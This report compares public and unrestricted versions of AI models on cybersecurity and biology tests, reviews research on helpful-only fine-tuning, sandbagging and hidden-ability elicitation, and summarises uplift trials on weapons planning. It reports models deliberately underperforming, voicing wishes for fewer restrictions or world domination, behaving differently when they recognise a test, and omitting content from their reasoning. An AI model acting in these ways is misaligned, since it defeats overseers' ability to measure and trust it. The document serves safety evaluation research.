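In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 to vetted organisations and Claude Fable 5 to the general public. Fable 5 is the same model with extra classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and a few other subjects. Mythos 5 is not helpful-only, so comparing the two shows the effect of the classifiers but not of safety training.

Anthropic says the cybersecurity classifiers use a small detector that reads the model's internal activity during every conversation. If the detector flags something, a separate AI model helps decide whether to block the request. When a request is blocked in Anthropic's own apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user sees a notice. Customers who connect to Fable through their own software get a refusal unless they arrange for another model to take over.

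Anthropic did not publish cybersecurity scores for Fable 5. The model's classifiers had fired consistently on all the cybersecurity tests, so the company concluded that Fable 5 would perform almost exactly like Opus 4.8. If that is right, the effect of the classifiers is the difference between the cybersecurity scores of Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8.

| Test | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8, standing in for Fable 5 |
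|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: known software flaws reproduced from a description | 83.8% | 78.1% |
| OSS-Fuzz: programs in which the model caused a memory-safety crash or worse | 80.0% | 61.5% |
| OSS-Fuzz: programs in which it gained at least some power to alter memory | 32.4% | 18.2% |
| ExploitBench: average stages reached, out of 16, in attacking Chrome's JavaScript engine | 10.75 | 5.56 |
| Firefox 147: attempts that ended in a working exploit | 88.4% | 8.8% |

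The two models are fairly close at finding or reproducing software flaws, but Mythos 5 was ten times as likely to build a working exploit for Firefox, meaning code that turns a flaw into a usable attack. Opus 4.8 often got part of the way but failed to finish. The public product and the restricted one would therefore look nearly equal on CyberGym but far apart on the Firefox test.

Opus 4.8 may be an imperfect stand-in. On ExploitBench, Fable's classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after an average of 27 turns, so a user could have got some work out of the stronger model before the block. On the other hand, the Opus scores may be higher than an ordinary Fable user would get. Anthropic directs people who need help with security work that could serve attack or defence to Opus 4.8 through a verification programme, which suggests that unverified users face limits there as well. Customers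 whose software has no fallback get no answer when a request is blocked.

Most people rarely encounter the safeguards. Natural20's newsletter article *mythos 5 just got released* reports that, according to Anthropic, Fable falls back to Opus in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. In the other sessions, users have roughly the same model as the vetted organisations. They could accurately say that Fable writes code or analyses documents about as well as Mythos does, without knowing how well it builds exploits. This may be one reason why some people can cite experience to argue that the public already has the same capabilities, while others can cite it to argue that the public has nothing of the kind.

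The biology results are harder to interpret. Mythos 5 scored 0.56 on the virology test and Opus 4.8 scored 0.47, so classifiers that sent every question to Opus would lower a Fable user's score by about nine points. But Anthropic took the Mythos score from an earlier helpful-only snapshot. It says it did not directly compare that snapshot with the finished model, although it expected their dangerous abilities to be broadly similar. The nine-point gap may therefore reflect differences in training as well as the switch from Mythos to Opus.

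A helpful-only model can also score lower than an older model. On one long virology task, the helpful-only snapshot of Mythos 5 scored 0.77, against 0.82 for Opus 4.7. Anthropic attributed the lower score to Mythos writing shorter answers and skipping small steps that earned points, and did not treat it as a real loss of ability. In this case, the developer knew the model well enough to correct for a misleading score.

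### How the line moved with the next release

In September 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, again with identical parameters. Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Claude Opus 5, the newer Opus model, on almost all the cybersecurity tests Anthropic reported, including ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz and Firefox 147. But Anthropic also changed what the classifiers block, and any Fable 5.1 user can ask the model to look for vulnerabilities in source code.

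An Opus model's scores therefore no longer show how well Fable finds flaws in source code, because Fable 5.1 may answer such requests itself. This decision about access brought the public's view of the model closer to the company's on this task. An opinion of the public version formed in June would have been out of date by September. Enterprise customers can also benefit indirectly from the restricted version, Mythos 5.1, because it powers a security product that Anthropic offers to all of them.

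Written safety instructions, a much simpler safeguard, also made a difference. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but it did better when Anthropic tested it in the company's consumer app, which adds these instructions to each conversation. People using the same model may therefore see different behaviour depending on whether they reach it through the app or through their own software.

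Anthropic also tested how well a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 could run an online influence campaign. The score fell in the range Anthropic associates with a higher tier of danger. The company called the result inconclusive because the test may have become too easy and the campaign's targets were simulated people. Using a helpful-only version prevents refusals from affecting the score, but it doesn't make the test realistic.

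### Removing an ability instead of hiding it

All of these safeguards leave the ability in the model. A developer can also weaken the ability itself by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. The Chinese company Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, removing material about cyberattacks lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for its predecessor.

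The model's failure rate doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, but it kept most of its hacking ability. Moonshot gave up 9.5 of the 57.5 points the new model would otherwise have gained over the old one, about a sixth. One likely reason is that hacking relies heavily on general programming skill, which a company that sells a coding model needs to keep.

Fable's classifiers seem to cut the success rate on the Firefox test from 88.4% to about 8.8%. The size of this reduction can't be compared directly with Moonshot's because the tests are different. The more important difference is that Fable's reduction applies only to people who go through Anthropic's service, while Moonshot's smaller reduction applies to everyone who has the model, including people who download it and strip out its refusals. Organisations that Anthropic has approved have Fable's full ability, and so would a thief with a copy of its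 parameters.

This matters most for open-weight models. Dombrowski and colleagues point out that a developer can't filter what people type into a model running on the users' own computers, or cut off their access to it. The remaining safeguard is the model's training, which can also be tampered with. They cite research in which further training restored abilities that developers had tried to make a finished model unlearn. Leaving material out of training from the start may be harder to reverse, because the model has less to recover, but Kimi's two scores don't show whether it is.

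If Moonshot's staff trained Kimi K3.1 Pro to refuse nothing, it would still know less about attacks because of the data removed from its training. Their impression of its hacking skill should therefore be close to that of an outsider who had removed the model's refusals. By contrast, a helpful-only version of Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol can show staff abilities that users of the product can't access.

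### Which version of the claim holds up

Nearly all of these results fit the claim that the public and unrestricted versions are the same underlying model. The claim is true of Fable and Mythos, and GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on knowledge tests suggest that safety training removed little or nothing of what those tests measure. But users of the public version may still see less of what the model can do. The two versions differed most on long, openly harmful tasks, such as evading DNA screening or building an exploit, and these tasks matter most for judging catastrophic risk. On factual questions that look harmless, the public version was often as informative as the unrestricted one.

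Helpful-only models are therefore most likely to change a developer's mind about these harmful tasks. A developer who becomes more worried after the DNA screening test has learned something new, but still has to weigh it against how awkward the method is to use. If the railfree version's answers to ordinary virology questions make a developer much more worried, the developer is probably reacting to something the public model would also have shown.

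These tests are weaker evidence on whether a determined user can reach the same abilities, because most of them record what happened when someone simply asked. With open-weight models, a determined user largely can. It is less clear for other models. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to refuse some high-risk prompts, which shows that some requests get through without much effort. Anthropic describes getting past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards as extremely difficult, though not impossible. But it thinks a sophisticated, well-funded state would have a significant chance of reaching Mythos 5's unrestricted biological abilities if it made a determined attempt, for example by stealing the model.

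Comparisons between companies give the best support for the claim that the public is only months behind. The UK's AI Security Institute tested several models on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Mythos 5 completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5, the strongest fully public model the institute had tested at the time, in 2 of 10. By the time OpenAI published its card for GPT-5.6 in July, a month after Anthropic's, the institute had found that GPT-5.6 Sol completed the attack in 7 of 10. With so few attempts, the difference between 6 and 7 is meaningless, and even the difference between 2 and 6 could partly be luck. The virology scores are similarly close, at 55.5% for Sol in OpenAI's own testing and 56% for the helpful-only Mythos snapshot.

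So a company's restricted model may stay ahead of publicly available models only briefly, at least on some tests. But the institute had early access to Sol, and OpenAI's safeguards might stop members of the public who tried the same attack. OpenAI says that Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on its earlier models. Publicly available models may therefore catch up in capability while ordinary users see less of what those models can do.

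## Whether a helpful-only model is a faithful stand-in

When developers compare capability scores with and without safeguards, they treat the helpful-only model as the released model minus its refusals. This is accurate only if the training that removes the refusals changes nothing else. Researchers have found that it often changes much else, which could lead developers to overestimate or underestimate risk.

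### What changes along with the refusals

The fullest examination is *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* (2026), a paper from the MATS and Anthropic Fellows research fellowships. It tests five existing helpful-only models. Three are versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The other two are based on Alibaba's Qwen models: Jinx, a helpful-only version of Qwen3-32B, and an "abliterated" Qwen3.5. Abliteration edits a model's parameters to delete the internal pattern behind its refusals.

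The researchers sent the models harmful requests and then asked how they felt about having answered. They also asked harmless open-ended questions to look for emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. In some other tests, users described delusions, and in others the researchers told the model in advance to refuse anything harmful.

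| Helpful-only model | Misaligned on other questions | Leftover refusals | Regret after complying | Endorsed delusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jinx | often, sometimes extremely | on topics censored in China | yes | yes |
| Abliterated Qwen3.5 | somewhat | – | – | yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | rarely | – | – | yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | often | yes | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | – | sometimes | – | yes |

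A dash means the researchers did not single the model out for that fault. Jinx suggested that users commit crimes, expressed a wish for world domination, and occasionally cited instructions, which nobody had given it, to ignore human laws. Sonnet 4 was much milder and mostly expressed a wish for fewer restrictions so it could help users better. The researchers think this is a natural result of training a model not to refuse, but could be very dangerous in a highly capable model.

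Jinx and Sonnet 4.5 would answer a harmful request and then, if the user asked about the answer, call it inappropriate. This suggests that the training was shallow.

Most of the models also kept helping with harmful requests when told to refuse them in the system prompt, the standing instructions developers usually use to control a model. They could follow other system prompts. A model that simply did what it was told would have refused, so the training seems instead to have broken their ability to refuse.

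Even after the refusals were gone, some answers were still biased. Alibaba trains Qwen models not to discuss topics that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. The abliterated Qwen no longer refused to discuss them, but like Jinx, it often gave answers extremely favourable to the party. Removing the refusals didn't reveal the model's unfiltered knowledge, because other training still shaped its answers.

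The researchers also looked for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on a test. They gave each model simple arithmetic problems, a goal, and information suggesting that a high score would interfere with that goal. The helpful-only Opus 4.5 underperformed much more often than the ordinary version. Ordinary Opus 4.5 often recognised the situation as a test and rejected the premise, while the helpful-only version put the assigned goal ahead of accuracy. The other helpful-only models sandbagged about as much as their ordinary counterparts, or less.

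### Is the training to blame?

The researchers did not know how most of the existing models had been made, so they trained their own from Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models. The training data consisted of examples of compliance with harmful requests, mixed with mathematics problems to preserve the models' general ability. The new models developed many of the same faults, and their misalignment generally grew as training went on.

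Any further training can disturb a model, so the researchers also trained control models, replacing the harmful examples with the same amount of benign data. These models still rarely complied with harmful requests and showed no severe misalignment, which is good evidence that learning to comply caused the damage. The amount of damage also depended on the source of the compliance examples, which may help explain why existing helpful-only models differ so much.

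OpenAI had reported something similar a year earlier in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Before any further tuning, 7% of its helpful-only GPT-4o's answers to open-ended questions were misaligned, as judged by another model. The researchers attributed this to the helpful-only training. When they trained this version on harmless human-written data, the percentage rose to as much as three times its original level. Testers often train a model a little further to bring out its best work, and this result suggests that doing so can make a helpful-only model even less like the product, even if the training data is harmless. In another experiment, OpenAI rewarded its o3-mini model for giving wrong information or insecure code, and the resulting misalignment was strongest in a helpful-only version.

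Removing refusals by abliteration might do less harm than training a model to comply. A commenter on *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* who had spent a week on similar experiments reported that abliteration left a model's other tendencies mostly intact but didn't remove all refusals. Training for full compliance caused some misalignment. This is one person's informal result, and the abliterated Qwen in the study was still somewhat misaligned.

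Starting from a base model, which has had no safety training to undo, doesn't solve the problem either. The researchers taught several base models to follow instructions using only harmless mathematics. Some then refused harmful requests, presumably because they had learned to refuse from their pretraining text. When the researchers trained base models to comply, misalignment was often worse than in models that had started with safety training. So some models may never have had a version that was both helpful and naturally free of refusals.

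### Training a helpful-only character

Most of these faults are avoidable. The researchers wrote a constitution describing how a helpful-only model should think and behave, then trained models on questions about the constitution and on harmful requests. In a more elaborate version, they also trained the models on invented documents based on it.

Both methods reduced misalignment and regret, and made the models more likely to refuse when a system prompt told them to. Otherwise, the models still complied with nearly everything. They also kept endorsing users' delusions, although the researchers had tried to train them not to. They were more misaligned when they answered without reasoning first.

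The more elaborate method, training on invented documents, produced the most consistent character but also the least trustworthy test scores, which is awkward for a developer. Models trained this way sandbagged on the arithmetic test significantly more than ordinary models or the other helpful-only ones. Occasionally they did so when nobody had given them a goal, and their reasoning referred to an imaginary one, such as getting deployed.

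### How a developer could be misled

Suppose a tester asks the helpful-only version of a new model about its goals, and it replies that it would like fewer restrictions. The helpful-only training may have created this ambition, or the new model may already have it and safety training may cover it up. To help tell which, the tester can ask the safety-trained version the same question, which it has no obvious reason to refuse. If only the helpful-only version gives the alarming reply, helpful-only training is the likelier explanation, although safety training could also have taught the other version to keep quiet about the subject.

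The alarming reply may still matter for stolen and open-weight models, because anyone who trains away their refusals could cause the same side effects. But the developer would be wrong to assume that the reply shows how the product behaves.

A model that endorses delusions could also seem more capable than it is. If it approves an absurd belief, it may approve a flawed experimental plan too, and a tester without the relevant expertise could mistake that approval for competent help. None of these studies tested this possibility, but it is another reason to have experts check a helpful-only model's answers.

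A developer can make the opposite mistake by assuming that a model that never refuses is performing as well as it can. Leftover refusals are easy to spot when the model states them openly, but sandbagging is harder to detect because a deliberate wrong answer looks like any other. A low score is therefore weaker evidence that a helpful-only model lacks an ability than a high score is that it has one, because a model can fail a test for many reasons but will seldom pass a hard one without the ability.

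### Checking a helpful-only model for sandbagging

Anthropic looked for this problem when it tested Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. It had an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, read 2,440 transcripts from tests of dangerous abilities, of which 1,700 came from biology tests of the helpful-only version and 740 from AI research and cybersecurity tests of the ordinary Mythos 5. The reviewing model scored each transcript from 0 to 10 for signs of sandbagging, such as refusal, deliberate inaccuracy or unhelpfulness, and gave a separate score for anything else unusual or concerning. A researcher then examined every transcript that scored above 1 for sandbagging or above 3 for general concern.

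There were nine such cases:

- In six, the helpful-only model considered refusing but decided to make a proper effort.
- In two, it stated in its reasoning that it should not try too hard to get a DNA order past safety screening.
- In one, a model avoided a trick that would have made a program look faster than it was. This was good conduct and not sandbagging.

The two DNA cases are the most worrying. Evading DNA screening was also the task on which the public and helpful-only versions of GPT-5.6 Sol differed most, so testers most need the helpful-only version to perform as well as it can there. The two cases came from 1,700 transcripts covering several tests, so the share on this task must have been higher than two in 1,700.

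Anthropic concluded that the hesitation added some uncertainty but probably had no significant effect. The hesitation did not seem to lead to refusals or materially worse work, and other models make similar compromises on the DNA task simply because it is difficult. The helpful-only version usually disclosed the weaknesses of its answers, so expert testers would probably have noticed any holding back. Several of the tests most important to Anthropic's assessment were also not harmful enough to cause hesitation.

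These are reasonable arguments, but the check depends heavily on the model writing down its intentions. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos 5 obeyed restrictions on the content of its written reasoning, such as avoiding certain words, 64% of the time, compared with 30% for Claude Opus 4.8. A model that can leave things out of its reasoning on request might also be able to do so unprompted. Nothing in Anthropic's results suggests that Mythos 5 did this, but reviewing transcripts is a poor way to detect it.

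In some transcripts, the helpful-only model also recognised that it was being tested. In one, it wrote that the task resembled published biosecurity exercises and gave this as part of its reason for helping. This recognition seems to have made the model more cooperative. That would help testers measure its ability but could mislead them about how readily it would help a real attacker.

Anthropic also compared the behavior of the two versions of Mythos 5 directly, using a helpful-only version of Opus 4.8 to run about 1,450 investigations of each, most of them containing many conversations. Like the ordinary version, the helpful-only Mythos 5 very rarely took harmful actions on its own initiative. The two versions differed most in their apparent wellbeing and in how well their actions matched their stated views. The helpful-only version would say that helping with misuse was wrong and then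 help, which resembles the regret that researchers saw in the helpful-only Sonnet 4.5.

The audit was light, with a limit on the investigator's actions and no realistic computer systems for the models to act in. Still, it suggests that the helpful-only Mythos 5 was a fairly good stand-in for the ordinary model's behavior, and much better than Jinx was for Qwen's. Developers therefore need to repeat the comparison for each helpful-only model they use.

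### Why compliance is not the ceiling

Testing a helpful-only model, even one that complies fully and tries its hardest, shows only what it can do without further training. An attacker who has the parameters can train it further for a particular purpose. OpenAI tried to estimate how much such training would add to a model's abilities before it released the open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. gpt-oss is now well behind the best models, but the experiment is still useful because it separated removing refusals from trying to maximize ability.

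Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, imagined an attacker with expert knowledge and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build a similar model from scratch. They first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to almost zero, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained one version to do as well as possible in biology, using a web browser, and another to do the same in hacking.

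On long-form questions about biological threats, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. After further training, it beat the human experts' score of about 20%. It still scored below the experts' 54% on finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even though the researchers had built training data for that skill. They attributed most of the overall improvement in biology to removing refusals and adding a browser. A tester using a plain helpful-only version would therefore have seen much of the improvement, but would have missed some of it without a browser.

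In the hacking tests, gpt-oss had never refused, so there were no refusals to remove. Extra training raised its score on professional-level challenges only slightly, within the margin of error. Every version failed all the simulated network attacks unless the researchers gave it hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management or giving up too early, which training on hacking did little to fix. None of the other methods the researchers tried added more than four percentage points.

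The biology version of gpt-oss scored one point higher than OpenAI's o3 on one of OpenAI's own tests and lower on the others. On SecureBio's tests, the two scored about the same on average. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" level of danger. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach that level in biology or cybersecurity even after this training.

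Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have reached the true maximum. Their training sets were small and had no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, and their tools were simple. An attacker might also restore knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out of the pretraining data. Even a deliberate attempt at the worst case therefore gives only a lower bound.

For o3, which people could use only through OpenAI's service, the study also treated a helpful-only version's biology scores as an upper limit on what attackers could get through jailbreaks or by splitting a harmful question into harmless ones. For gpt-oss, by contrast, the helpful-only version was only a starting point. Developers who get used to treating helpful-only scores as the worst case for a hosted product could therefore underestimate the danger from a stolen or open-weight model.

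### Can testers find an ability that a model hides?

To test whether elicitation works, researchers need a model with a hidden ability they already know about. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) made such models by training them to do well only when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password.

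These early experiments, on models far smaller than today's best, were encouraging. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, training on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Without good examples, researchers could instead reward the model for good answers, which often worked but less reliably. This lower reliability is a problem for the most dangerous abilities, because nobody can write the examples if a model knows more than any expert. Greenblatt and colleagues also pointed out that this kind of training doesn't measure what a model would gain from tools or a much larger training run.

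*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of recovering a model's hidden abilities, including training it not to refuse. Methods that trained the model further generally worked best, according to the summary in *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026).

Later experiments were less reassuring. In Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, one team secretly trained two models to sandbag, or deliberately underperform, on certain tests and three honest models to behave oddly in harmless ways. A second team had to identify the sandbagging models. After 160 hours without being able to train the models, it had classified only one of the five correctly, accusing all three honest models and missing one of the sandbagging ones. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly.

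One method the second team tried in effect made each model helpful-only. Refusals fell to almost nothing, but no model did better on the tests, and most scores dropped. Earlier researchers had recovered hidden abilities this way, though often with training material much closer to the tests. Taylor and colleagues also warn that training a model not to refuse could itself produce sandbagging if it removes only the open refusals and leaves the model underperforming covertly.

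Training on one correct example of the exact task worked much better and recovered the full hidden ability of both sandbaggers, although the team ran out of time to try it on the test that would have exposed the second. The method could also make testers overestimate how much ability a model had been hiding. It raised an honest model's score on a science test by 10 percentage points, so the team continued to suspect that model. On the one test where the second sandbagger underperformed, training on a single example raised its score by about 35 points, but the password raised it by only 13, so the other 22 or so points were new improvement.

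In 2026, Jang and colleagues found that models trained to underperform could resist an attempt, modelled on the gpt-oss study, to draw out their abilities with rewards. They also found that training the models on good examples soon restored those abilities.

Training on correct answers doesn't always work either. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) reused test models from *The Elicitation Game* in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*. Ordinary training on correct answers reached an average accuracy of only 28% and 18% on two password-locked models. Putting five worked examples in the prompt reached 58% and 51%. A new method, which adjusts the few internal components whose activity changes most when the model underperforms, reached 52% on both.

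The five examples reached only 27% and 28% on two models whose abilities researchers had hidden differently, while ordinary training reached 58% and 29%. Testers who relied on either method alone would have badly underestimated some of these models, without knowing in advance which ones.

In all these experiments, researchers hid the ability on purpose. Taylor and colleagues caution that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that underperforms because of its own goals. But a model that reasons openly about underperforming might be easier to catch. The helpful-only Mythos 5, for example, was caught when it wrote that it should not try too hard.

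## Trials of what people achieve with model help

A helpful-only model can answer a dangerous question correctly and still cause no harm if the person asking can't use the answer. Researchers run uplift trials to measure how much better people do at a task with a model than without one. A good trial can help estimate the added chance of success in the formula for expected harm, which a tester can't learn by reading the model's answers.

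### What the control group decides

In a typical uplift trial, researchers randomly assign people to two groups. One group gets a model and the internet, and the control group gets only the internet. Everyone attempts the same task, and experts score the results without knowing who had the model. Without random assignment, the model group might do better only because its members were already more skilled.

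The size of the uplift depends on what the control group can use. In a hypothetical example, people score 30 out of 100 with the internet alone, 45 with a public model and 50 with a helpful-only model. The helpful-only model's uplift is 20 points over the internet but only 5 over the public model. A developer who wants to know how much AI has changed the risk needs the 20-point figure. The 5-point figure measures only what the helpful-only model adds to the help people can already get from the public one.

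Most trials use an internet-only control group, so they produce the first kind of figure. Anthropic measures uplift against the tools available in 2023, when models were much weaker. A fixed baseline is useful because a company that compared each new model only with the last one might find a small uplift every time and overlook a large cumulative one. But the measured uplift also includes help people could already get from older public models.

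The word "uplift" can also mislead. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids it as a main term because it implies an improvement that the evidence doesn't always support.

### The first trials of written plans

In January 2024, OpenAI published a trial of 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students. Participants worked on tasks involved in creating a biological threat, and graders marked their answers out of 10. The control group used the internet, while the others also had a research version of GPT-4 with weaker safeguards than the public one. With GPT-4, accuracy scores were higher by 0.88 points among the biologists and 0.25 among the students, and completeness scores were higher by 0.82 and 0.41. None of these differences was statistically significant, so chance could easily explain them.

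*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) summarises a similar trial that RAND, a research organisation, ran with public models from the summer of 2023. RAND assigned 15 teams to plan biological attacks with or without a model, and found no significant difference in how workable their plans were. Refusals hindered some teams. But weaker safeguards made no clear difference in OpenAI's trial, so the models of the time may have helped little even without refusals.

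By 2025 the results looked different. Anthropic tested whether Claude could help people plan how to acquire a biological weapon. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that compares AI companies' safety practices, groups of 8 to 10 contractors had up to two days to write a plan. The control group had only basic internet resources, and the other groups also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Gupta and colleagues put the uplift at 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Sonnet 4.

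These ratios compare the quality of plans. A plan that scores 2.53 times as high is not 2.53 times as likely to work, because one serious mistake can ruin an otherwise good plan. Anthropic said that even the highest-scoring plan in an earlier trial contained mistakes that would make it fail in the real world. The groups were also so small that one or two unusually good or bad participants could change the ratio a lot.

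### Biologists with a helpful-only Mythos Preview

Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview describes a harder test. PhD-level biologists with no background in biological weapons had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked the protocols for 18 critical failures, any of which would make the procedure fail.

| Who wrote the protocol | Protocols | Average critical failures |
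|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with helpful-only Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Helpful-only Mythos Preview by itself | 5 | 4.0 |

The Mythos group wrote significantly better protocols than a control group of six biologists who used only the internet. It also had about a third fewer critical failures than the Opus 4.6 group. But nobody produced a complete protocol, and the best ones written with Mythos and with Opus 4.6 each had two critical failures. If every critical failure really is fatal, Mythos improved the protocols, but none of those written with it would work. Anthropic had decided to consider the result notable if the average number of critical failures fell below 1.8.

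The gap between Mythos and Opus 4.6 is also uncertain. Biologists using Opus 4.6 averaged one more critical failure than those using the older Opus 4.5. The Opus 4.5 group could spread its work over four days instead of three, and different people took part, so differences of this size may have little to do with the model. Anthropic describes only the Mythos version as helpful-only. If the Opus 4.6 version sometimes refused, part of the gap between it and Mythos comes from safeguards rather than ability.

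Mythos did about as well alone as with a biologist, which suggests that the biologists added little to the written protocol. They would matter much more in a laboratory. Anthropic stresses that experts would find even a perfect protocol difficult to carry out.

In a second trial, ten PhD-level biologists used Mythos Preview for up to 16 hours to plan a catastrophic biological attack. Graders found no plan that was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. Sometimes the model developed a participant's idea in detail without pointing out that it wouldn't work.

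### Expert-level instructions, ordinary plans

Gupta and colleagues, who mostly worked at Amazon, ran one of the largest uplift trials so far. They recruited 527 people with at most limited training in the relevant science and asked them to plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. One group used only internet search, another had a pre-release model from the start, and a third planned without the model and then revised their plans with it. Sixty-seven experts evaluated the plans without knowing which ones had been made or revised using the model.

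The experts also judged the model's instructions to be at least as good as those of an experienced teacher with a PhD in 69% of the chemical cases, 68% of the radiological ones, 26% of the nuclear ones and 19% of the biological ones. Despite the similar chemical and radiological scores, only the radiological plans improved enough to meet the researchers' standard for material uplift. People with a search engine wrote chemical plans that were nearly as good as those written with the model's help.

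To meet the strict standard, an improvement had to be statistically significant and cover at least a tenth of the scoring scale, both for people who started with the model and for those who used it to revise. There was some sign of a smaller benefit, which would not have counted, in the non-scientific parts of the chemical plans. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the experts could only estimate how likely the plans were to work.

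After the trial, the developers trained the model further against radiological misuse and updated the filter on its conversations. When they repeated the test, the model no longer crossed the threshold. A staff member who remembered only the first result would have judged the model's ability correctly but wrongly believed that the product still crossed the threshold. Of these trials, this one comes closest to measuring how much the same model helps people before and after its developer adds safeguards, although Gupta and colleagues don't describe the first version as helpful-only.

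### Novices with public models

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested what novices could do at a computer with publicly available models. The researchers, from the data company Scale AI, SecureBio and elsewhere, recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten came from subjects such as English and philosophy, and alternated between tasks with and without models. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, and usually did one long task each. The model group could switch between several models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, with their public safeguards on, while the control group had the internet.

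The tasks came from eight sets of biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17% with models. Zhang and colleagues report this as being 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is a ratio of odds, which is slightly larger than the ratio of accuracies. Novices with models outperformed experts working without AI on three of the four problem sets that the experts had also attempted.

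The models often scored higher alone than the novices did with their help. On a set of molecular biology questions, the best model scored 0.49 alone, while novices with models scored 0.25. A developer who looked only at the model's score would have overestimated what these users achieved with model help, even though the task was just to answer questions.

On one virology task, the groups with and without models had statistically similar scores, at 0.53 and 0.58 respectively. Zhang and colleagues think this is because they gave everyone the paper describing the central method, which left less for the models to find. The researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so the result isn't reliable, but it fits the idea that a model adds less when people already have the right source.

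Zhang and colleagues also looked at whether safeguards hindered participants, and 89.6% of those with models gave no indication in their responses of difficulty getting past them. The researchers conclude that current safeguards hardly reduce dangerous use. That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports, because someone who doesn't mention a difficulty may still have had one, and many of the questions looked too harmless to trigger a refusal. Participants could also switch to another model when one refused. Claude Opus 4 refuses most of the questions on SecureBio's human pathogen test, yet novices with a choice of models scored 0.41 on it, against 0.10 for the control group. For questions like these, how much help the public can get depends on the least restrictive good model available.

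### Novices in a laboratory

In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site tested whether this kind of help carries over to physical work (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, but Hong and colleagues don't call them helpful-only.

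Over eight weeks, the participants worked in a real laboratory on tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

The trial had too few successes to show much about the main measure. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* notes that one or two lucky participants could change the result. Two more successes would have put the model group ahead. Even if models had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial with success rates this low would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

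People with models did better than the control group on four of the five individual tasks, and more of them reached each step for 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Of those with models, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the control group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that models make success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is less reliable than the main measure, but it makes a very large effect unlikely.

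A company shouldn't dismiss a modest benefit on each task, because the benefits can compound. If someone has a 40% chance at each of three independent tasks, the chance of completing all three is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 6%. Multiplying each chance by 1.42 raises the chance of completing all three to about 18%. This calculation probably exaggerates the effect, since the real tasks were not independent and Hong and colleagues estimated a 1.32-fold increase for the three core tasks together.

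Hong and colleagues also asked participants how useful they thought the models were. Between weeks two and eight, people with models became less convinced that the models had helped them, while people without models became more convinced that models would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

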